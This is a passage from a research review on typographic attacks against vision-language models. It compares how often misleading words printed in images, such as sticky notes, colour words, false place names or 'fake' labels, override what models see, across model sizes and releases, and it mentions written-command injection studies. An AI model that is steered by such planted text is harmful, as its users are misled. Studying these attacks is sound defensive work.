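Accuracy fell about two and a half times as much on questions about attributes as on questions about objects. This held whether the text was a single word across the photograph, a full sentence on top of it, or a sentence underneath, and all three layouts did about the same harm. Unlikely scenery also misled the models, lowering accuracy by 26 points.

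Wang and colleagues report larger effects in the body of their paper than in this table. The 20-to-24-point difference for text laid over objects comes from the body, which also gives a difference of more than 40 points for distracting symbols, compared with less than 4 in the table. The two sets of figures can't come from the same results, because the body's average accuracy with matching content (85.2 percent) is lower than every matching score in the simpler half of the table. The table may leave out some weaker models, but the researchers don't explain the discrepancy. The table is better for comparing question types because it lists each task separately. In both sets of figures, accuracy falls about twice as much for attributes as for objects, or more.

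The researchers asked about the word in some pictures and about the object or attribute in others, but the table separates the results only for coloured words. Most models were more accurate on questions about the word, so accuracy on questions about the object or attribute alone may have fallen further than the table shows.

### Why attributes might do worse

A picture is often weaker evidence for an attribute than for an object. Few people would confuse a backpack with an umbrella, but whether a cake is plain or fancy is partly a matter of opinion, so a "plain" label deserves some weight.

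There is indirect evidence that models rely more on text when a picture is unclear. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked six models to locate a marker on a ruler from a blurred picture and a sentence that gave a slightly different position. All six gave the picture more weight when it was more reliable than the sentence, though they adjusted less than an ideal observer would. The sentence was in the prompt, and models might treat text inside a picture differently.

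The matching word may also account for some of the 41 points, because it can improve uncertain answers about attributes more than easy answers about objects. Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy without any text, so we can't tell how much the matching word helps.

The word also plays an unusually large role in a few of the attribute pictures. In one, the letters of "CIRCLE" form a heart-like outline, so the model can't process the shape without also processing the word.

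### Writing on the object itself

Contradicting text on an object's own surface lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points. This small drop may not mean that text rarely misleads models in photographs of packaging, where most writing is on the object. A correct label should make the question easier, but the models scored only 86 percent when it was on the surface, compared with 98 percent when it lay over a photograph. They may have missed some of the writing, or the generated pictures may have been harder for other reasons.

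In the harder version of the task, which combines two conflicts in one question, accuracy with text on the surface fell from 64.3 percent with matching text to 37.2 percent with contradicting text. The gap between objects and attributes also disappeared, as accuracy fell by 45 points for objects with a word laid over them and by 40 points for attributes. The ranking of question types may therefore depend on how difficult the questions are.

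### Asking for the word instead

The reversed questions show that most models are better at ignoring the object than at ignoring the word. On the pictures of objects with text, 35 of the 47 models did better when the question asked for the word. Average accuracy was 82.0 percent for words and 72.1 percent for objects, but the gap varied widely between models.

Results were more even for coloured words. Of 43 models, 37 named the ink about as well as they read the word, with the two scores within 5 points of each other. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models recognise colours about as easily as they read, but have more difficulty recognising objects. If so, text has an advantage over objects but not over colours.

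### How people do on the Stroop task

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a colour. When the word interferes, they slow down but seldom make mistakes. In *Cerebral pulsatility might be a driver of neurofunctional reorganization*, a study of ageing, younger adults took an average of 906 milliseconds when the word interfered and 779 when it was neutral. Their error rate rose only from 2.0 to 3.8 percent with interference. Older adults made more errors, 14.7 percent with interfering words and 6.0 percent with neutral ones.

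*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports how well people name the ink colour of a written word, as a comparison for text-only language models. People were right 97.6 percent of the time when the word and ink matched and 92.5 percent when they conflicted. Only some of the errors in the conflicts came from answering with the written word. People did this in 4.2 percent of conflicts, which is in effect a human override rate for ink colour.

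The human advantage depends partly on taking enough time, because people do worse when they answer very quickly. In *The Role of Intelligence Quotient and Emotional Intelligence in Cognitive Control Processes*, participants answered in less than half a second on average, and their error rate rose from 2.9 percent with matching words to 17.5 percent with conflicting ones.

The rate also depends on how well the assistant can read. Xie and Alanwar note that the word "red" in green ink slows a fluent reader but has no effect on a child who hasn't learned to read. An assistant that reads poorly can look resistant to written text for the same reason, as MiniGPT-4 did in earlier tests.

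### Colour words shown to open models

Teker and colleagues found much more interference in six open models than Hou and colleagues report for people. Teker and colleagues used 100 images, showing each of ten colour words in each of ten inks, so the word and ink conflicted in 90. When they asked what colour the word was, Kosmos-2, a small early model, never reported the ink. InstructBLIP named the ink in 28.9 percent of the conflicts. LLaVA-1.6 named only the ink in 54.4 percent, and was the only model asked this question that named the ink more often than the word.

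LLaVA's figure is based on 90 images, so its margin of error is about 10 points either way, and the question's ambiguity makes the figure harder to interpret. The figure is also in doubt because the appendix lists a score of only 12 percent for LLaVA without explaining the difference, and labels the model version 1.5 in that passage.

The researchers gave Qwen2-VL-7B clearer instructions. When they asked only for the ink colour of the text, the model named the ink in 60.0 percent of the conflicts. A longer instruction that also told it to ignore the written word reduced this to 31.1 percent. The researchers suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn the model's attention to it.

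### How much wording can change one model's answers

Teker and colleagues then tried nine wordings on Qwen2-VL-7B, and its score ranged from 24 to 97 percent. These figures appear to include the ten matching images, because a test on 90 images could not produce most of them. If the model got all ten matching images right, as it did in the main test, then:

share of conflicts answered with the ink = (score − 10) ÷ 90

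The rate on the conflict images alone ranges from 16 to 97 percent, so the same model and pictures can produce very different results.

The researchers attribute the high scores to specific and unambiguous wording, but that doesn't fit all nine results. An instruction to "State the ink color of the letters" scored 37 percent, while "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" scored 97. The two ask for the same thing, and the word "ink" makes the lower-scoring one more specific, if anything. Mentioning the written word doesn't fully explain the low scores either, because the lowest-scoring instruction, which began with "Ink color only", never mentioned it.

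The rate varies somewhat even when the wording stays the same. One of the nine prompts was identical to the short instruction from the main test. The model named the ink in 60 percent of the conflicts the first time and, by the calculation above, in about 53 percent the second. A difference of a few points between two prompts therefore means little, but this variation is much too small to explain a difference of 60 points.

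Small changes in a question's wording can also affect answers about colour when the picture contains no misleading word. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, making a banana purple, for example. Asking for the colour of "the banana" instead of "the object" made the six models they tested 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to name the colour shown.

### Why the colour results disagree

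In Wang and colleagues' table, accuracy on ink colour fell only from 96.8 to 93.1 percent when the word named a different colour, a drop that could be due to chance. The choice of models is probably a large part of why this differs from Teker and colleagues' result. Teker and colleagues tested older open models, and some, such as BLIP-2 and Kosmos-2, were not designed to give one-word answers on request. Wang and colleagues included many larger models and some commercial ones.

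The questions also differed. Wang and colleagues specified whether the ink or the word mattered and offered two possible answers. Teker and colleagues deliberately left this unclear for most of their models and let them answer freely.

A third study supports both explanations. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, gave 13 open models pictures with two colour words each and told them to report only the ink colours, without reading the words. The 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL made no mistakes. Qwen2-VL-7B had also been told explicitly to ignore the word, yet it was right in only 31 percent of the conflicts, so clear instructions aren't enough for every model.

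Twelve of the 13 models gave the correct ink color for a conflicting second word a higher probability when the first word had also conflicted with its ink. InternVL3.5-4B made errors on 17.5 percent of conflicting second words after a matching first word, but only 2.5 percent after a conflicting one. People show a similar improvement, which psychologists attribute to greater mental control after a conflict. Hu also suggests a simpler explanation, that the first conflict clarifies the task. When a word and its ink match, reading the word and naming the ink give the same answer.

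The average in Wang and colleagues' table may also hide a few models that did badly. In the body of their paper, the 43 models were on average 8.4 points better at reading the coloured words than at naming the ink, although 37 of them had a gap of less than 5 points. The other six must therefore have had an average gap of at least 29 points:

(43 × 8.4 − 37 × 5) ÷ 6 = 29

A small average effect across many models is thus compatible with a strong effect in some of them.

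### When the question is part of the picture

Even recent models follow colour words more often when the question is also in the image. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What Color Is the Text?*, showed 16 models words in unusual colours, such as "bronze" in the shade called denim. They asked "What color is the text?" either by typing the question in the prompt or by drawing it in the picture and telling the model to answer it. They ran the commercial models in April and May 2026.

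When the question was in the prompt, GPT-5.2 gave the written colour for 13.5 percent of the images in the harder set, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for 8.0 percent. Moving the question into the picture raised those rates to 25.0 and 14.0 percent. The rate rose for all 16 models and reached 83.5 percent for Qianfan-VL-8B, a small open model. Models may be more likely to repeat a coloured word near a written question because the word looks like the answer.

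The models rarely named the exact shade, because there were 59 possible names. Zhao and colleagues therefore also sorted the shades into 11 basic colours and looked only at images where the ink and the word belonged to different basic colours. With the question in the picture, the models named the ink's basic colour 38.4 percent of the time and the written word's 21.6 percent, so difficulty with unusual colour names can't explain all of the word's influence.

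Older models seem to have particular trouble with questions written inside images. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) moved questions about ordinary photographs into the photographs themselves, without adding any words that contradicted them. On a standard test of whether models report objects that aren't there, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP fell from about 84 percent to nearly chance, while Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 80.2 to 84.3 percent. The study attributes the difference to the older models' CLIP-based encoders, which focus too heavily on areas with text. That may also help explain why InstructBLIP did badly on Teker and colleagues' colour words.

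A warning can reduce the override rate without making the answers much better. Zhao and colleagues tested a prompt that described the Stroop conflict, using their easier set with the question still in the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B then gave the written colour for 4.0 percent of the images, down from 44.5 percent, but its exact accuracy rose only from 0.5 to 3.0 percent. Nearly all of its other answers were also marked wrong, but only the exact shade counted, so some may have been reasonable, such as "blue" for denim.

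### The same assistant on different questions

Three assistants took both this colour test and Westerhoff and colleagues' sticky-note test. The table compares how often, in percent, each one answered with the written word for objects and for colours. The colour figures are for the harder set.

| Assistant | Object beside a handwritten note | Ink colour, question in the prompt | Ink colour, question in the picture |
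|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 12.5 | 47.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 2.5 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.0 | 10.0 | 78.5 |

With the question in the prompt, GPT-4o followed the written word more often for colours than for objects, while both Gemma models followed it more often for objects. GPT-4o therefore looks far more resistant than Gemma 3 4B on sticky notes, but less resistant on ink colours. LLaVA-1.5's rates varied less in TypoD, from about 40 to 64 percent across four kinds of question, but that test used the same answer format for all four.

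The answer format probably accounts for some of the contrast in the table. The sticky-note test had two options, but in the colour test a model could name any of dozens of other colours, which leaves more room for errors unrelated to the word. This would lower Gemma's colour rates relative to its object rates, but it can't explain why GPT-4o's rate went up.

GPT-4o's higher rate may partly reflect the unusual colours. The harder set pairs fairly similar shades, so the written name can seem to describe the ink. In a separate experiment with lists of five conflicting colour words, GPT-4o was 91 percent accurate, according to SciTechDaily, so its override rate was at most 9 percent. That rate would still be higher than its rate for objects beside sticky notes if most of its errors came from giving the written word instead of the ink colour.

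## Do larger models follow the word less?

Models usually follow the word less once they are large enough, but how often they follow it doesn't fall steadily with size. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude from their sticky-note photographs that a larger language backbone makes an assistant less vulnerable to misleading text. They tested two model families at three sizes each. In both, nearly all of the improvement comes with the largest model, and the middle one does no better overall than the smallest.

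The best available test of whether larger models follow the word less is to compare models of different sizes within one family. Models from different companies also differ in their training data, encoders and release dates, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. For example, Llama 3.2 Vision 90B followed the handwritten word about twice as often as the smaller LLaVA-1.6 34B, but that gap may not be due to size.

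### LLaVA and Gemma at three sizes

The table shows override rates, in percent, for the sticky notes and for the two older collections of photographs that Westerhoff and colleagues also used.

| Assistant | Handwritten notes | Typed notes | RTA-100 | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 41.6 | 38.6 | 48.8 | 46.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 42.0 | 44.6 | 44.0 | 45.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 15.2 | 14.9 | 18.5 | 10.9 |
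| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 35.2 | 39.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.0 | 35.2 | 49.5 | 55.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18.3 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 19.1 |

In every column, the largest model's rate is less than half the middle model's. The gaps range from 19 to 36 points, too large to be sampling error even on PAINT, which has 110 images.

Moving from the smallest model to the middle one brought no such gain. On handwritten notes, LLaVA-1.6 7B and 13B differ by only five photographs out of 1,162. The 13B model did worse on typed notes and better on RTA-100. Gemma 3 12B followed the word more often than Gemma 3 4B by 6 points on handwritten notes and 10 on RTA-100, while sampling error could account for only about 4. The 12B model also followed the word more often in both versions of Zhao and colleagues' ink-colour test.

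Gemma 3 improved only between the 12B and 27B models, even though the parameter count little more than doubles there and triples between 4B and 12B. Uneven spacing between the sizes therefore doesn't explain the pattern.

GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o mini, but their undisclosed sizes make that comparison less useful.

### Size, or a different language model?

A change of language model is another possible cause of LLaVA's improvement. The override rate fell between the 13B version, which uses Vicuna, a chat model derived from Meta's Llama, and the 34B version, which uses a different language model, Yi. The 7B version exists with either Vicuna or Mistral, and Westerhoff and colleagues don't specify which one they tested. If it was Vicuna, then the only increase in size that kept the same kind of language model, from 7B to 13B, made no difference on handwritten notes.

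The choice of language model could matter a great deal. LLaVA-Llama3 8B is about as large as LLaVA-1.6 7B and has the same vision encoder, yet it followed 60.5 percent of the handwritten words, compared with 41.6 percent for the 7B model. Size can't explain that 19-point gap, but the language model probably explains part of it, and differences in training may explain the rest. Similar differences could account for much of the 27-point fall between LLaVA's 13B and 34B versions.

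Gemma is a cleaner comparison because Google built the three sizes as one series with the same vision encoder. The 30-point fall between its 12B and 27B models is therefore the best evidence here that size itself helps, but it comes from only one pair of models, which may also differ in training.

Westerhoff and colleagues tested whether the encoder was responsible for LLaVA's weakness by training a copy of LLaVA-1.5-7B with a more resistant one. When the encoders were tested alone, handwritten notes lowered the new one's accuracy by 25 points and the original's by 65. The swap did not clearly help LLaVA. With the notes visible, the copy was 45.5 percent accurate, compared with 54.7 percent for the original model. With the notes covered, the copy was also less accurate, at 89.7 percent compared with 97.2 percent.

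Changing the encoder's inner workings has also done little for assistants so far. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* reports that suppressing the text-focused components of five CLIP-type models raised their accuracy on RTA-100 by 12 to 23 points. A similar intervention on the encoders of seven assistants raised their average accuracy on RIO-Bench, the test with words printed on everyday scenes, by less than 2 points. The method may find the wrong components in assistants. But if it finds the right ones, most of the difference between vulnerable and resistant assistants must come from elsewhere, probably from the language backbone or from how the encoder and backbone were trained to work together.

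### Other families on everyday scenes

RIO-Bench gives less support to the idea that larger models do better. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, InternVL3.5-14B was about 5 points less accurate on conflict images than the 8B version. Gemma 3 12B was about 4 points more accurate than Gemma 3 4B, although the smaller model did better on handwritten notes. A larger model may recognise more objects in a busy scene, which would raise its accuracy even if it followed the written word just as often.

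The 8B version of Qwen3-VL did better than both the 4B and 30B versions. The 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it is unclear whether it counts as the largest of the three or the smallest. If the number of parameters used per token matters most, its low score is less surprising.

Apart from the unusual Qwen model, the largest assistant in these tests has 14 billion parameters. The results therefore don't contradict the improvements in Gemma and LLaVA at 27 and 34 billion, but they do suggest that below about 15 billion parameters a larger model is not reliably safer.

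### A trend across many families

Wang and colleagues tested whether size mattered across all their open models, which range from 1 to 110 billion parameters. On the simpler tasks, small models were much less accurate when the word and picture conflicted than when they matched, while the largest models were about equally accurate in both cases. They found this pattern in both their laboratory tasks and their realistic pictures. They show it as curves without listing the rates for each size, so readers can't tell how much doubling a model's size helps.

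On harder tasks, which they call "squared", size had a different effect. A squared task contains two conflicts instead of one. Suppose that the target is the word "RED" in blue ink, and the model has to choose between two other printed words:

- "BLUE" in red ink
- "RED" in blue ink

The instruction is to pick the option whose word names the target's ink colour. The target's ink is blue, so the right answer is "BLUE", even though that option is printed in red. The model has to ignore the target's word and then ignore the ink of the options. The wrong option looks exactly like the target, so a model that matches by appearance would pick it. When all the words match their inks, matching by appearance gives the right answer.

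Small models could only guess on the squared tasks, but larger models did worse than that on conflicting images, scoring below the 50 percent expected from guessing. In the squared task with words laid over objects, accuracy averaged over all models was 71.9 percent without a conflict and 26.5 percent with one. Because the second score is well below chance, the conflict must be pulling models towards the wrong answer.

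Wang and colleagues compare this with how people answer under time pressure. With less than about 200 milliseconds to process a picture, people can only guess. With 200 to 400 milliseconds, they take in enough to be misled by the conflict, and with more time they mostly overcome it. The researchers suggest that adding parameters affects a model the way adding time affects a person. On a simple task, small models would be misled by the conflict and large models would mostly overcome it. On a squared task, small models would still be guessing, and large models would only just have begun to be misled.

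The comparison is incomplete because the squared tasks lack the last stage, recovery, even in the largest models. A wrong answer in a squared task is also not an override in the usual sense, since a model may choose the wrong option for its appearance and not for what it says. The trend also mixes models from many developers, so better training could explain some of the apparent effect of size.

Models of different sizes also tended to be better at reading the word than at naming the object. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the preference will take changes to the models' design or training.

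### Reading has to come first

A larger model might follow the word more often because it reads better. The override rate depends on both the share of words that a model reads and the share of those that it follows, so a model that reads better can be misled by words it would otherwise have missed.

As an invented example, suppose a small model reads 40 percent of the words and follows 60 percent of those. Its override rate is 24 percent. A medium model that reads 90 percent and follows 50 percent has a higher rate, 45 percent, even though it is better at both reading and judging. A large model that reads 98 percent and follows 15 percent has a rate of about 15 percent.

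The override rate rises as long as reading improves by a larger factor than following declines. Between the small and medium models, reading improves by a factor of 2.25 and following declines by a factor of 1.2. Once models read nearly every word, further progress can come only from following fewer of them, so the rate should start to fall.

The rising part of this pattern is clearest in CLIP-type models, which score captions instead of writing answers. Westerhoff and colleagues tested several trained on CommonPool, a large collection of captioned images from the web. The table shows one model for each amount of training, with accuracies in percent and the drop in percentage points.

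| Training examples | Model | Accuracy, note covered | Accuracy, handwritten word | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 13 million | ViT-B/32 | 74.7 | 74.3 | 0.4 |
| About 128 million | ViT-B/32 | 88.1 | 89.8 | −1.7 |
| About 1 billion | ViT-B/16 | 98.0 | 88.7 | 9.3 |
| About 13 billion | ViT-L/14 | 99.5 | 74.7 | 24.8 |

The second model picked the right caption for 88 percent of the clean images, so it could recognise most of the objects. The notes didn't reduce its accuracy, probably because it had not learned to read them. The two models with more training recognised nearly everything in the clean images, but their accuracy fell much more when the notes were added. The amount of training, the size of the model and the size of its image patches all vary in this table, so it can't show which of them matters most.

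Patch size probably contributes. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are similar in size, but ViT-B/32 divides the picture into patches 32 pixels wide, while ViT-B/16 uses patches 16 pixels wide. On pictures with handwritten notes, accuracy was 60.8 percent for ViT-B/32 and 39.7 percent for ViT-B/16. Smaller patches preserve more detail in the letters, which would make the words easier to read.

Most of the assistants in these comparisons seem to have passed this stage. Westerhoff and colleagues list public reading scores for several LLaVA-1.6 models, all with the same vision encoder. On TextVQA, a test of questions about writing in photographs, the 7B model with Vicuna scores 63.8 percent, the 13B model 66.9 percent and the 34B model 69.3 percent. On OCRBench, a reading test scored out of 1,000, the same models get 532, 537 and 574. The 34B model, which scored highest on both tests, also followed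 the word least on the sticky notes. This is compatible with the argument, because if a 7B model can already read most short notes, reading slightly better would do little to make it follow the word more often.

Wang and colleagues found a similar relationship across their 47 models. Models that were better at reading the word on a picture of an object also tended to be better at naming the object (correlation 0.61). If better reading mainly made models easier to mislead, the correlation should have been weaker or negative, although general ability raises both scores and could hide some of the harm. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, found the opposite for written commands, which averaged 134 characters. Across five models, the better readers obeyed the commands more often (correlation 0.86).

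However, reading ability doesn't explain why Gemma 3 12B did worse than Gemma 3 4B. The 4B model followed 42.0 percent of handwritten words and 35.2 percent of typed ones. If it had done better because it read poorly, it should have followed fewer handwritten words than typed ones, since clear type is easier to read.

### Does a rise and then a fall fit the data?

If reading improves first and judgement later, the override rate should rise with model size and then fall. A good test needs more than three sizes. The table lists five CLIP-type models from smallest to largest, with their override rates in percent. They range from about 150 million to 2.5 billion parameters and were all trained on the same collection of captioned images, LAION-2B. The sticky-note rates come from Westerhoff and colleagues, and the others from *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept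 Localization*. The edited photographs are 5,000 ordinary pictures to which an image generator added a wrong name in a form such as a street sign, neon sign or watermark.

| Model | Handwritten notes | RTA-100 | Edited photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 33.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 32.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.0 | 42.0 | 36.9 |
| ViT-g/14 | 38.1 | 45.8 | 36.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 29.1 | 32.5 | 31.0 |

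In all three columns, the rate is highest for one of the middle sizes, and the largest model's rate is close to the smallest's. On RTA-100, the rate rises with each increase in size up to the peak, then falls with each increase after it. The other two columns depart from this pattern by less than half a point, well within sampling error. On two smaller collections, the rate also peaked at ViT-H/14, but the largest model's rate stayed about 6 points above the smallest's.

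This pattern is weaker evidence in LLaVA and Gemma because three sizes often show it by chance. If a steady rise or a steady fall also counts, three different rates break the pattern only when the middle size has the lowest one. That happens in two of the six possible orders, so random numbers would fit two times in three. With five sizes, only 16 of the 120 possible orders fit, or 13 percent. The encoders are therefore a stricter test, but all three columns use the same five models, so they are not three separate confirmations.

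Training can also change the rate by as much as size does. Westerhoff and colleagues tested a second version of ViT-g/14 that had seen about a third as many training examples. It followed 30.8 percent of the handwritten words instead of 38.1, which would remove most of the peak at that size. Training data matter even more. Among ViT-B/16 models, accuracy on handwritten notes ranges from 39.7 to 91.8 percent depending on the training data. These differences could explain why the researchers found no clear relationship between size and accuracy across all 99 CLIP-type models. A rate that rises and then falls with size could also produce that result, since the two trends would partly cancel out.

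Among the assistants, Gemma 3 fits the rise-and-fall curve on handwritten notes and RTA-100, though apparently not because of reading. LLaVA-1.6 shows a rise and fall on typed notes but only a fall on RTA-100. InternVL3.5 got worse with size, which fits the curve if its models are still on the rising side. Qwen3-VL fits only if its 30B model counts as small. For written commands, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* that small models could often read the text but rarely obeyed it. In two of four families, the rate of obeying rose with size and then fell for the largest model.

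Even if the curve is real, its peak is at a different model size each time. The CLIP-type models peak at around 1 billion parameters, while Gemma's highest rates are at 12 billion. Results on the squared tasks suggest that a harder task may move the peak to a larger size. So parameter count alone can't show whether an assistant is before or after its peak. To find out, researchers would need to test one family at many sizes and ask each model to transcribe the word as well as name the object. They could then count overrides only among the words the model had read.

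## Do newer releases follow the word less?

Some newer releases follow written text much less often than their predecessors did, while others show no clear change. A search found no test of how often a written word overrides a plainly visible object in GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the leading models in December 2026.

### Which figures can show a trend

Rates from different studies are an unreliable measure of progress, even when the studies use the same photographs. Three groups tested LLaVA-1.5 on the object photographs from TypoD, with a wrong category printed on each. Cheng and colleagues found an override rate of 64 percent for the 13-billion-parameter version. Waseda and colleagues found 56 percent for that version and 48 percent for the smaller version. *SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) found 44 percent with the word in the centre of the picture. All three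 groups tested the same release, so the 20-point spread must come from the model's size, the lettering, the prompt or other details. A 20-point improvement between an old paper and a new one could have the same causes.

Comparing releases on the same test is safer, so the table lists pairs that allow this, with rates in percent. The place-name rates come from Li and colleagues' test, in which models guessed where photographs were taken. They give the share of guesses within 50 km of the false place named on a sign. The other rates come from tests in earlier sections.

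| Older release | Newer release | Test | Older rate | Newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Ink colour, question in the prompt | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Ink colour, question in the picture | 47.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | False place names | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | False place names | 11.5 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | False place names | 10.0 | 6.7 |
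| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | False place names | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.6 7B | Handwritten sticky notes | 45.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Words on everyday scenes | 31–34 | 24–28 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | Llama 4 Scout | Handwritten sticky notes | 29.0 | 11.9 |

In four of the nine comparisons, the newer release clearly follows the word less often. In the other five, the rates differ by less than 4 points, and most of those differences could be due to chance. The place-name rates are based on 1,732 photographs, so a gap of less than about 2 points between two models is weak evidence of a real difference.

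Only the last three rows involve words that contradict objects. The place-name test is less relevant because a sign can be reasonable evidence of where a street is.

### GPT

No test here covers both GPT-4V and GPT-4o. GPT-4V lost 6.7 points when Qraitem and colleagues put a random class name in the margin, and GPT-4o lost 2.7 when Westerhoff and colleagues put an unrelated word on a sticky note. These drops are hard to compare because the first test asked for exact aircraft models and pet breeds, while the second asked for ordinary objects.

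The results are mixed from GPT-4o onwards. GPT-5.2 was much less likely than GPT-4o to repeat a colour word when the question was inside the picture, but no less likely when the question was in the prompt.

Whether the newer models follow false place names less depends on the measure. On Li and colleagues' 100-point scale for closeness, false names lowered GPT-4o's score by 26 percent compared with the same photographs without text, and lowered the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 by 19 percent each. But the newer models guessed the named places at least as often as GPT-4o did.

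Oddly, GPT-5.4 located even the unedited photographs less accurately than GPT-4o did, scoring 40 to GPT-4o's 47. Li and colleagues asked every model for coordinates without reasoning, which may disadvantage some models more than others.

Results for the small GPT models are more encouraging. *QuISE* reports that GPT-4.1-mini, from 2025, was right on 99.1 percent of the handwritten sticky notes, while GPT-4o mini was right on 84.7 percent in Westerhoff and colleagues' test. The two studies used the same photographs, so the lettering can't explain the gap, but the prompt or the image size could. This is fairly good evidence of progress, though testing both models in one study would give stronger evidence.

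### Claude and Gemini

Neither test compares an older and a newer release from the same Claude model line. The sticky-note test included only one Claude model, Claude Sonnet 4. Li and colleagues tested three later models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the false place in 20.1 percent of its guesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 in 11.4 percent. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest model line, so its higher rate may reflect size as much as age.

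Gemini has two pairs, both from the place-name test. Gemini 3 Flash was better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on every measure. The Pro models hardly changed, perhaps because Gemini 2.5 Pro already had the lowest rate of all 20 models. False names lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 12 percent from its text-free level and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 11 percent.

These low rates partly reflect the strict 50 km limit. When Li and colleagues asked for only the country, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the false text in 38 percent of cases and GPT-4o mini in 57 percent. They also asked both models to list the visual and written evidence and say whether the two agreed. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the conflict in only 14 percent of the edited photographs, and GPT-4o mini in 33 percent. An explicit warning raised Gemini's figure to 49 percent and lowered GPT-4o mini's to 19 percent. Neither model improved at both detecting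 the conflict and locating the photograph.

### LLaVA and Qwen-VL

At 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-1.6 scored 4 points higher than LLaVA-1.5 on sticky notes, which is within sampling error. The larger improvement seems to have come later. In *QuISE*, LLaVA-OneVision-8B was right on 92.9 percent of the handwritten notes, compared with 58.4 percent for LLaVA-1.6 7B in Westerhoff and colleagues' study. Both studies used the same photographs, and the 34-point gap is hard to explain by the prompt alone.

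Qwen3-VL-8B did moderately better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on RIO-Bench, the test they share. No comparable pair of results was found for Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. Their colour-word results come from different studies that used different questions.

### The newest releases with a published rate

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) ran a different kind of test on the newest GPT, Claude and Qwen models with any published rate. In *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, they asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated fakes. They then printed the wrong answer across the top of each picture, or two random words as a control.

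Lee and colleagues counted only pictures that the model had judged correctly without added text, so the rates show how often the text changed a right answer to a wrong one. The table gives results in percent for 1,250 real and 1,250 generated images. Qwen3.8 has two rows because they ran it with and without a reasoning step before the answer.

| Assistant | Real: accuracy without text | Real: changed by random words | Real: changed by "fake" label | Generated: accuracy without text | Generated: changed by random words | Generated: changed by "real" label |
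|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.2 | 6.7 | 32.9 | 48.7 | 3.9 | 45.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9 | 8.9 | 61.0 | 41.8 | 6.9 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3.8, direct | 93.0 | 15.8 | 42.4 | 51.5 | 4.7 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3.8, reasoning | 77.4 | 24.6 | 87.1 | 53.0 | 14.6 | 68.8 |

The label changed far more answers than random words did, so the models were reacting to its meaning and not just to the presence of lettering. On real photographs, the difference was 26 points for GPT-5.4 and 52 for Claude Sonnet 5. But the rates vary with the pictures. On a second collection, the "fake" label changed 19 percent of GPT-5.4's right answers and 30 percent of Claude's.

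These figures are much higher than GPT-4o's 3 percent on sticky notes, but they don't show that the newer models are worse. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 recognised fewer than half of the generated images when the images had no text, which suggests that they could make out little in them. A model has some reason to believe a label when it can't tell what a picture shows, but not when a clock is in plain view.

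How believable the text was also made a large difference. Lee and colleagues tried file paths, which show where a computer stores a picture. A path that implied AI generation turned 80 percent of GPT-5.4's right answers about real photographs into wrong ones, and 97 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's. A path that implied a genuine photograph changed only 17 and 14 percent, respectively, of their right answers about generated images, so the models can evidently read a text without following it.

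The test also allows a rough comparison between two Qwen releases of similar size. Lee and colleagues tried Qwen3.5, with 27 billion parameters, on a smaller set of 200 images, again with reasoning. The label changed 89 percent of its right answers about real photographs and 66 percent of those about generated images. For Qwen3.8, with 24 billion parameters, the rates on the full set were 87 and 69 percent. The image sets differ, and the Qwen3.5 figures have margins of error of 7 to 10 points, but these results don't suggest that the newer release resisted the label better.

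Lee and colleagues tested three models with and without reasoning. Reasoning made the models follow the text more often in 42 of 48 comparisons, some of which used written commands instead of labels. In their examples, a model that reasons can cite the misleading text as evidence for its verdict. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite with LLaVA-1.5, which followed the word less after describing the picture. Describing the picture may help only when it clearly shows the answer.

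The published rates for contradicted objects come from even older models. The newest Claude model with such a rate is Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, about a year and a half before Claude Fable 5.2. The newest OpenAI model with one is GPT-4.1-mini, also from 2025. It is older than GPT-5.4, which is itself a major version behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini's only figure that involves objects is the mixed score for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model.

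### Do newer models resist all words, or only unlikely ones?

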